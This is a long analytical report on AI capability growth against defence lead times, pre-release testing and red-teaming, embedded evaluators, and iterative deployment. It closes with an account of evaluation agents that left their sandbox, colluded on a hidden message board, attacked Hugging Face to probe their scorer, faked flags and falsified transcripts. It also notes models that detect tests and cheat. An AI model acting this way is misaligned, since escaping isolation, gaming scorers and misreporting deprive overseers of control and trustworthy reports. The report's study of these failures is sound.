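A patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study it to find the original flaw and build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of that flaw. This used to require scarce experts, but Anthropic found that frontier models have largely removed that obstacle. In the tests described in Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos Preview worked from 21 patches for the core of Windows and produced its first demonstration attack within 31 minutes. It went on to build eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. It also built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches.

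Open-weight models were doing similar work by October. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could attack six Firefox releases using fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet shipped to users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000. Users could not have protected themselves by updating promptly, because there was no update to install.

Real attackers are also fast. According to Digital Today, they exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in Marimo after 9 hours and 41 minutes. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a count of 884 vulnerabilities first known to be exploited in 2025. Attackers used 29% of them on or before the day the public record of the flaw appeared. But only about 1% of all the vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025 had confirmed attacks by the end of the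 year, so a defender who can predict which ones will be attacked has far fewer to patch quickly.

An exploit that takes six hours to write can remain useful for weeks, because repairs take longer. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. By industry convention, the finder of a flaw usually gives the developer 90 days before publishing details. Companies then need more time to install the patch, since they have to test it and often shut systems down to apply it. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the known flaws it studied in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days.

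### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Several partners were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck, and some maintainers of open-source software asked Anthropic to slow down.

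Anthropic's public dashboard tracks only the open-source part of the project. Openwall (2026) recorded the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports that had been patched doubled, while the number of unpatched reports tripled. Over these 23 weeks, the number of reports grew by about 149 a week and the number of patches by about 23.

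Little's law, a result from the study of queues, helps to interpret these numbers. In a steady system,

items in progress = arrival rate × average time each item takes

There were 4,458 open reports. If maintainers fixed every report in two weeks, 149 new reports a week would leave about 300 open at any time, so the two-week average from May probably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already fixed. At 23 patches a week, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

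Some of that backlog does not need fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside check, often at their request, and these may include false alarms. Other bugs are real but too minor to fix, and Anthropic may not notice every patch. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also says the company lowered some totals in November after finding duplicate reports.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports worse results. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its list of candidates but marked only 15 more as fixed, for a total of 217. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's figure of 629 is higher because it includes fixes that maintainers released but the ledger did not mark "fixed". Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, though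 its individual figures are correct.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the low number of patches in May and criticised Anthropic for withholding details in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He also disputed that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. The low count may mean that many of the findings were unimportant or that defenders fixed them first, but it doesn't show which.

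Low-quality reports take up reviewers' time just as good ones do. In Anthropic's earlier Firefox work, 112 reports led to 22 accepted vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that, at half an hour to two hours per report, checking alone would take 56 to 224 hours. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings that yielded one minor flaw. Of 34 later reports that curl published, the project rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

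Organisations with paid staff have repaired software much faster. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026, using an automated system that removed duplicates and tested patches before release. Business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is about 700 a week, some 30 times the rate on the open-source dashboard, though the bugs may have been easier to fix. Anthropic says this is because these firms were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually rely on volunteers. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, has fixed 400 open-source vulnerabilities through its Lightwell project (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). Anthropic has also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities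 of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The evidence that bugs are being found faster than they are fixed is therefore strong for volunteer projects but weaker for large companies, whose repairs are mostly not public.

By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The rise began about five months after Glasswing, which is close to the measured lag of open models. The timing alone does not show that those models caused it. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

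### Lead times in biology

Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun. OpenAI had just reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best closed models on biology tasks by mid-2026 and refused none of the risky ones. If such tests measure what a novice would need, this buffer lasted about 16 months, from February 2025 to June 2026. That is longer than the lag in cyber, but several obvious defences take about as long or longer.

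One of them is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and who is buying it. President Biden ordered a screening framework in October 2023, and officials published it six months later. It was due to take effect in April 2025, 18 months after the order, for buyers with federal research funding. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. Even under the original framework, a buyer without federal money could still use a supplier that did no screening.

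Protective equipment can be ready immediately if somebody has paid for it beforehand. The US government gave out about 85 million respirators from its stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. The manufacturer 3M, by contrast, had kept spare production capacity after an earlier outbreak and doubled its output within about two months.

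The fastest vaccine programme in history took 326 days, from when the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence was published to when Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020. A year later, more than half of the world's people had not completed the initial course. The international vaccine coalition CEPI wants to cut development to 100 days, but vaccines would still have to be manufactured and distributed after that.

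For known pathogens, governments can do much of this work before anyone attacks. The United States already stores enough smallpox vaccine for its population. Nobody can stockpile a vaccine for an unidentified pathogen, so a model that helps an expert design a new pathogen creates a separate threat, which would probably take much longer to prepare for.

### Whether defences arrive first

A buffer helps only if defenders finish before attackers get the capability. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a policy in which selected defenders receive a model immediately and the public receives it after a time w. Defenders finish deploying their protection at rate μ, and sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute at rate λ. If both waiting times are random with constant rates, the probability that the defence comes first is

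P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)w))

Commey assumes, without measuring it, that attackers take a little over a year on average to find substitutes for what is withheld (λ = 0.95 a year). If deployment takes two years on average and the public release comes after six months, the defence is in place first only 18% of the time. Never releasing raises this to only 34%, because attackers still find substitutes. If deployment instead takes three months on average, the defence is in place first 74% of the time with a six-month window.

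Restricting a model can even put defenders at a disadvantage. A state agency may be able to steal the model or use a foreign one, while a small hospital has to wait. In Commey's baseline, ordinary defenders need about 1.4 years to find a substitute, which is longer than attackers need. Commey does not conclude that developers should release everything, because open release also helps opportunistic criminals who would otherwise have no access, and nobody can recall the weights. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that open models have already made the dispute over restricted access pointless. That seems too strong while open models remain months behind on difficult exploits.

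Defenders need more than access to a model to deploy defenses faster. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare a buffer to China's COVID-19 lockdowns, which kept the virus out for two years but left many elderly people unvaccinated when restrictions ended. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, turn AI capabilities into tools that a water utility can use, and send engineers to install them. Glasswing began with large, mostly American firms. Hospitals and ports have old equipment and few security staff, and training more people could take years.

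### Six programmes at once

Suppose that a new dangerous capability appears every four months and that society needs 24 months of work to prepare for each one. By Little's law,

programmes running = (1/4 per month) × 24 months = 6

Each threat may be fixed, and each programme may succeed, but there are always six under way. When one finishes, another begins.

The same law gives the average number of threats that are widely available before their defences are finished. With a six-month buffer, each threat spends 24 − 6 = 18 months in that state, so there are 18/4 = 4.5 such threats on average. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

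| Scenario | Programmes running | Threats available before defences are ready |
|---|---|---|
| New threat every 4 months, 24 months of work, 6-month buffer | 6 | 4.5 |
| Buffer lengthened to 12 months | 6 | 3 |
| New threat every 8 months | 3 | 2.25 |
| Work shortened to 12 months | 3 | 1.5 |
| Forecasts let work start 18 months earlier | 6 | 0 |

A longer buffer makes society safer but doesn't reduce the work of preparing for each threat. If there are only enough specialists to run three programmes at once, society completes one every eight months while a new threat arrives every four, so the backlog grows by 1.5 threats a year. Toner's worry about facing several threats at once therefore applies whenever preparation takes longer than the interval between threats, even if AI progress is steady.

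The figures of four months and 24 months are illustrative. There is no agreed list of dangerous capabilities with dates, and many advances may create no new threat that needs a separate programme. But the measured times in biology make 24 months plausible for some defences, and overhauling the security of a country's hospitals could take longer.

### Defences that work against many threats

Society can shrink the queue by building defences that do not depend on knowing the particular threat. If general defences deal with half of the new threats, only one threat every eight months needs its own programme, and the number of programmes falls from six to three.

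Most of the catalogued vulnerabilities on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. A patch removes one flaw, while rewriting a component in such a language removes nearly all its memory errors, including those that only a future model could find. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 as its developers wrote more new code in memory-safe languages. This decline took five years, much longer than any buffer measured so far, but Google did not have to start over with each new AI model.

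Memory-safe code does not prevent logic errors. One of the most serious flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a security library used on billions of devices, and it let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The library omitted a necessary check, a mistake programmers can make in any language. Other general measures limit the damage when attackers exploit a flaw like this. Multi-factor authentication makes a stolen password less useful, detailed logs help staff notice an intruder, and offline backups let a hospital restore its records after an attack that nobody predicted. Anthropic recommends such controls partly because they "improve security without depending on any single patch landing in time."

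Clean indoor air has the same advantage in biology. Better ventilation and filters reduce the spread of many airborne pathogens, natural or engineered, and nobody has to identify the pathogen first. Respirators work similarly, and Toner suggests investing in antivirals that act on whole families of viruses. A vaccine usually protects better against the disease it targets, but these general measures can reduce infections during the months before a vaccine exists.

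General defences are hard to fund because their benefits are spread over many threats, some of which never materialise. Improving the air in buildings also takes years. A government that waits for the next dangerous capability before starting will not finish within that buffer, although the improved buildings will still be in place for later threats.

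## Testing and red-teaming between releases

Defenders get a head start only if somebody notices a dangerous capability before it spreads. This is mainly the job of testers, who examine a model before its developer releases it. Some work for the developer, and others work for METR, for government institutes such as Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, or for Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers.

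### One cycle

A complete round of testing has seven steps:

1. Access: the developer gives testers a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved at some point in training.
2. Elicitation: testers try to get the model's best performance on dangerous tasks by giving it tools, better instructions and repeated attempts. If they do this badly, they underestimate what a determined user could achieve.
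3. Attack: in red-teaming, testers deliberately provoke failures, for instance by trying to get past the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests.
4. Report: testers tell the developer what they found and how serious it is.
5. Fix: the developer retrains the model, adds a filter or limits who can use a capability.
6. Retest: testers check that the fix works and has not broken anything else.
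7. Release: the developer publishes the model, usually with a system card that describes the tests.

A developer that completes these steps can argue that release is safe, because testers either found no dangerous capability or could not get past the safeguards around it. The argument assumes that the findings stay true until the next test. Britain's annual car inspection relies on the same assumption, which is reasonable for cars because brakes wear out slowly. AI systems change faster, and UK AISI describes an independent evaluation as a "snapshot" of a given system.

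Testing and red-teaming repeat with each release, so a safety argument based on them need not assume a single shock. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that risk assessment as rigorous as the nuclear industry's could take decades to develop for AI, so companies should publish imperfect safety commitments early and revise them as they do products. The essay discloses that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. This approach suits continuing change, provided each round finishes before the next model makes it obsolete.

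### How long testers get

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and they found some worrying capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly (2025), which relayed a Financial Times report. By April 2025, eight people who had tested OpenAI's newer models said they were getting "just days". Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers had days where they used to have weeks. Outside testers often shared a single connection to the model and soon hit its usage limits, so they could not run large tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the voluntary arrangement, since testers who depend on a company's permission have to stay on good terms with it.

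The developers' and evaluators' own documents give a more mixed picture. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the testing durations disclosed in these documents, using an AI model for the research and checking some entries by hand.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Various red-teamers | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates |
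| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks (documents differ) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
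| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, on biological risks | 8 days |

Testing time fell from months to weeks or days during 2024, but it has not declined steadily since. METR had more than three times as long to test GPT-5 as it had to test o1-preview. For many other models, developers did not disclose how long testing lasted, and different testers run different tests. The claim that testing time shrank further in 2026 therefore depends mostly on what testers told Axios.

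These periods are short by the field's own standards. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most systemic risks. Of the models in the table released since September 2024, only GPT-5 came close. METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before release and spent three of those weeks testing. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

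Outside testing has become more common, though each round of testing has become shorter. In 2024, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* identified only one recent case of a developer giving a specialist evaluator access before release. Testers with ready-made tests can now do more in a week than GPT-4's testers could. But the tasks in those tests have grown from minutes to many hours of human work, and Axios found that the bigger tests use more and more computing power.

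### Releases that outrun the tests

Suppose that a full set of tests takes 10 weeks, that testers get access 3 weeks before release, and that the developer releases a new model every 8 weeks. The tests finish 7 weeks after release, one week before the next model replaces the one tested. The newest model therefore lacks complete results for 7 weeks in every 8.

With T for the length of the tests, A for access before release and R for the time between releases,

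share of time without complete results = (T − A)/R

as long as the answer lies between 0 and 1. Above 1, the tests never finish before the next release. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Hypothetical case | Share of time without complete results |
|---|---|
| 10 weeks of tests, 3 weeks of access, release every 8 weeks | 88% |
| Access starts 6 weeks before release | 50% |
| Tests take 5 weeks | 25% |
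| Release every 16 weeks | 44% |
| Release every 6 weeks | 100% |

These figures also assume enough testers to start on a new model before finishing the old one. A team that can test only one model at a time completes 5.2 a year while 6.5 arrive, so it falls further behind every year.

Incomplete testing is still useful. Testers can run the most important tests in the first 3 weeks. If a later test finds a problem, a developer can add safeguards to a model it runs on its own servers, but not to an open-weight model.

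Developers can give testers access earlier by sharing unfinished versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but testers then evaluate a model that differs from the one the public gets. Longer testing also takes up the developer's staff time and may delay a release, so the developer has a reason to keep the testing period short.

### How results expire

Even a complete set of results can go out of date in three ways.

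A new model can do things its predecessor could not. If METR's estimates are right, the time horizon of Anthropic's best model rose from about five hours to about twelve in two and a half months, so a finding that the company's best model usually fails at eight-hour tasks would have stopped being true within that time.

New tools can make an old model more dangerous. A model that could not complete an attack in testing might succeed once it can search the web or control other software. UK AISI therefore suggests testing again after a developer adds such tools, lets the model read longer documents or allows customers to fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). Outsiders can also make a model more capable by building better software around it, so a developer's test results may become obsolete without the developer changing anything or knowing.

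A test can become too easy as models improve. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) asks difficult questions from many academic fields, and the best score it first reported was 8%. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, though the model used tools, which may account for part of the rise. The exam's makers have released a refined version, but Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 already scored 68% on it in October.

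That exam measures general ability, but safety tests also become less useful as models improve. Failing a hacking test is evidence that a model is not a dangerous hacker. Once all models pass, the test cannot distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from an extremely dangerous one. Axios reported that many frontier models now score highly on routine cyber tests. The evaluation company EquiStamp has received a request for a harder version of one popular test, but building it would require software flaws that nobody has published. These sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, and EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

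A contaminated test is one whose questions or answers appeared in a model's training data. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of repairing real software, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores. Many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. A score could therefore be too high or too low, and adding a safety margin would not reliably correct it.

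Test results can also be misleading from the start because models are getting better at recognising tests, and Chan told Axios that they also increasingly cheat. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Investigating this takes more time and deeper access than ordinary testing, and IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that METR, Apollo Research and CAISI have too little of either.

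### Faster repairs

The repair half of the cycle can become much faster. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates its guardrail, a small AI model that screens requests to a larger model and the answers it gives. The harmful requests that get past the guardrail either put familiar harmful content in an unfamiliar form or concern a subject it never learned about.

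Sangfor's staff used to label examples by hand, retrain the guardrail, inspect its mistakes and repeat, which took 40 to 90 hours for each new threat. Under the new system, people spend about two hours confirming the threat and collecting examples. AI models then write roughly 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples in about five hours. Checking them and choosing the ones that are hardest for the current guardrail takes another three hours. Retraining takes six hours, for a total of 16. Two of the six updates in the study needed a further round of training and took 24 hours.

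Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, about seven a month. Staff had previously handled at most three or four a month. The system failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, and people took over. On one new category of misinformation, the guardrail's score rose from 22 to 99 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missed threats and wrongly blocked requests. Each update retrains on examples kept from every earlier threat, so earlier fixes mostly kept working after new ones were added. Sangfor employees co-wrote the study and drew most of its tests from their own customers' traffic, but the final version also scored above 92 on three sets of attacks that they recreated from other researchers' work.

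The study provides much less information about unforeseen failures. A repair begins only after people have confirmed a failure and gathered at least 30 examples, which may come from customers, published research or Sangfor's own red-teaming. The system can also flag unfamiliar subjects automatically, but it alerts staff only after finding at least 30 similar conversations. That threshold works for gambling advice, where the first 29 conversations do limited damage, but it would be a poor defence against a request that could cause a catastrophe the first time it succeeded.

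Fast repairs also help less when failures take a long time to notice. If people take 30 days to notice a new kind of attack, cutting the repair from 65 hours to 16 shortens the whole response from 32.7 days to 30.7, or by about 6%. The guardrail also screens only single requests and single exchanges, whereas an AI agent may work for hours. A filter also leaves the underlying model's behaviour unchanged. Fixing that behaviour takes longer, and the fix may not carry over to a stronger model.

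### Tests that keep up with growth

Testing throughout training avoids the wait for the next release. Automated tests can run on each new checkpoint, and specialists can investigate unusual results. UK AISI proposes testing whenever a model exceeds the previous best score on general benchmarks, during training or afterwards. Tests would then automatically become more frequent if capabilities improved faster.

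Testing during training also covers the period when only the developer's staff use the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise then, for example if a model tampers with the training of its successor. Testing the final version could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation before release. Automated tests still cover only problems that somebody has thought to test for, and they saturate like other tests.

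A safety margin deals with growth between tests. Let H be the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous, d the time in which capability doubles, and Δ the time until the next results. The developer should then strengthen its safeguards when a test shows

H / 2^(Δ/d)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 40-hour tasks, its time horizon doubles every four months, and the next test results are due in six months. The developer should act when a test shows a horizon of 14 hours, because the horizon would reach about 40 hours by the next results. With monthly results, the developer could wait until 34 hours. If the test might also understate the horizon by a factor of 2.3, an error ErnestScribbler found possible in METR's measurements, the six-month trigger falls to about 6 hours.

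The margin is only as reliable as the forecast behind it. If capability starts doubling every two months, a model that tested at just under 14 hours will reach 40 hours in three months, and the developer won't find out for another three months. A margin also requires a measure that rises with the danger, and developers have to agree on H before they have seen a model that reaches it. The developer must also pay for strong safeguards, or give up some uses of the model, well before the danger arrives.

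METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an example of a risk assessment tied to a stated period. Over four weeks, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and how each company monitored them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would quadruple between mid-March and mid-November, so the finding that agents could not make a rogue deployment very hard to stop would need a large safety margin or an early reassessment.

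### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months and can see far more than an outsider who gets a finished model. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving such a team "ongoing, employee-like access" as part of a wider plan to pace AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise the same month. In the hypothetical example above, the tests would finish in time if access began at least 10 weeks before each release and the model did not change too much in its last weeks of training.

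Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The table summarises their work, based on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

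| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |
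| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce says its access to OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

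By early December, Apollo Research and OpenAI were already in dispute over the scope of their assessment. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, even an excellent assessment could reveal little about the rest of that model's training or about the next model.

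Confidentiality is a harder problem for evaluators who study the pace of progress. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's November assessment removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Competitors would want evidence about why a company is speeding up, so the public may have to take evaluators' conclusions on this subject largely on trust. METR was at least free to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for its conclusions. In the earlier assessment of four companies, each company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

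Evaluators also need influence over decisions. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes may achieve little if their findings don't influence decisions about frontier development. At OpenAI, Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's full findings. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

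## Learning from early releases and from accidents

Testers cannot foresee everything that millions of users will do with a model, so OpenAI has also relied on releases to reveal problems, a policy it calls iterative deployment. The company releases gradually stronger systems, watches how people use them and applies what it learns to the next one. A related argument is that a limited accident will prompt people to act before a worse one happens. Both arguments allow for AI to keep improving, but they depend on people being able to learn and act before the next, larger failure.

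### From GPT-2 to limits on superintelligence

In February 2019 OpenAI released a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million parameters. It held back three larger versions for fear of misuse, then released them all within nine months, an approach researchers call staged release. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the intervals between releases left time to analyse risks, and that findings about the smaller models could guide decisions about the larger ones.

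OpenAI's GPT-2 was an easy case for staged release because all four versions already existed, and the largest did not improve while people studied the smallest. A staged release can also end early. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted servers, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

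OpenAI now describes its decision about GPT-2 as "outsized caution", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. The article also reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the gradual release was already iterative deployment. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

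OpenAI made its fullest case for releasing weaker systems first in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in early 2023. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is generally smarter than humans. OpenAI reasoned that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so society had to learn from experience. It argued that early releases would let people see the benefits and harms, adapt the economy and pass regulation "while the stakes are relatively low". They would also reduce the number of situations in which developers have only one chance to get something right.

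OpenAI said it would change its plans if releases did too much to help malicious people or to accelerate an unsafe race. It also expected that AI able to speed up its own development could make the final stages of the transition quick, even after a slow start. In that case, the steps would become large or very frequent just when mistakes became most dangerous.

In August 2026 Altman still argued that safety improves through real deployment, incident reports and repeated correction, and cited the experience of ChatGPT's billion users, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The proposal would require evidence before a capability arrives, whereas much of the learning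 in iterative deployment comes afterwards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

### What small steps can achieve

The lag equation shows when splitting a jump helps. Suppose that demand on society rises by D in total, in n equal steps with an interval T between them, and that an institution has response time τ. The gap is largest just after the last step, when

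gap = (D/n) × (1 − e^(−nT/τ)) / (1 − e^(−T/τ))

If a change arrives in four steps three months apart, roughly the GPT-2 schedule, the largest gap for a security team with a three-month response time is 39% of what a single jump would cause. For a legislature with a three-year response time, it is 89%, so spreading out the change helps the legislature little.

Splitting a change of size D into n equal steps lowers the peak gap but not the gap summed over time. Each step adds (D/n) × τ to that sum, where τ is the adaptation time, so the total is Dτ for any n. If harm is proportional to the gap, four small shocks do as much harm as one large shock of the same total size. Small steps help if large gaps do disproportionate damage, for example by overwhelming an institution, or if people learn something from the early steps that makes the later ones easier.

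That learning depends on four conditions:

- Small failures resemble large ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently as agents, so they could not fail as agents do.
- The response finishes before the next step.
- The harm is recoverable. Some failures may allow no second attempt.
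- Release does not speed up competitors so much that it cancels the benefit.

Competition after an early release can speed up change considerably. Google announced its chatbot Bard within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. If early releases shorten the response time τ by a fifth but raise the compound growth rate g by 30%, the product gτ rises by 4% and society meets a slightly smaller share of demand.

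### The warning-accident argument

An accident can serve as a warning only if it is serious enough to attract attention but limited enough that society can still respond. People then have to identify the cause, and those with power have to act on it before something worse happens. The scandal over AI-generated nudes worked this way in the EU, where a ban followed within eleven months.

A mild accident is easy to dismiss, but one severe enough to convince everybody may do irreparable damage. Engineers can also draw too narrow a lesson from a warning if they fix the particular vulnerability but not the behaviour that exposed it. The four conditions for learning from releases also apply to accidents, and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 tested most of them.

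### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which AI agents try to exploit flaws in software and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents instead communicated through an improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

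Many of these agents had impossible tasks. Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Agents also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

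Three investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It could also redact non-public information, but the investigators reported that it made no undisclosed redactions that mattered to their conclusions. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable.

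The attack followed two months of smaller failures, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out by date. On 12 May an agent left the first message for other agents in an internal store of software packages. On 26 May an agent used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI had rebuilt it by 8 July, and agents regained internet access and set up a new message board the same day. They were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI began to stop the evaluation on 19 July, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet.

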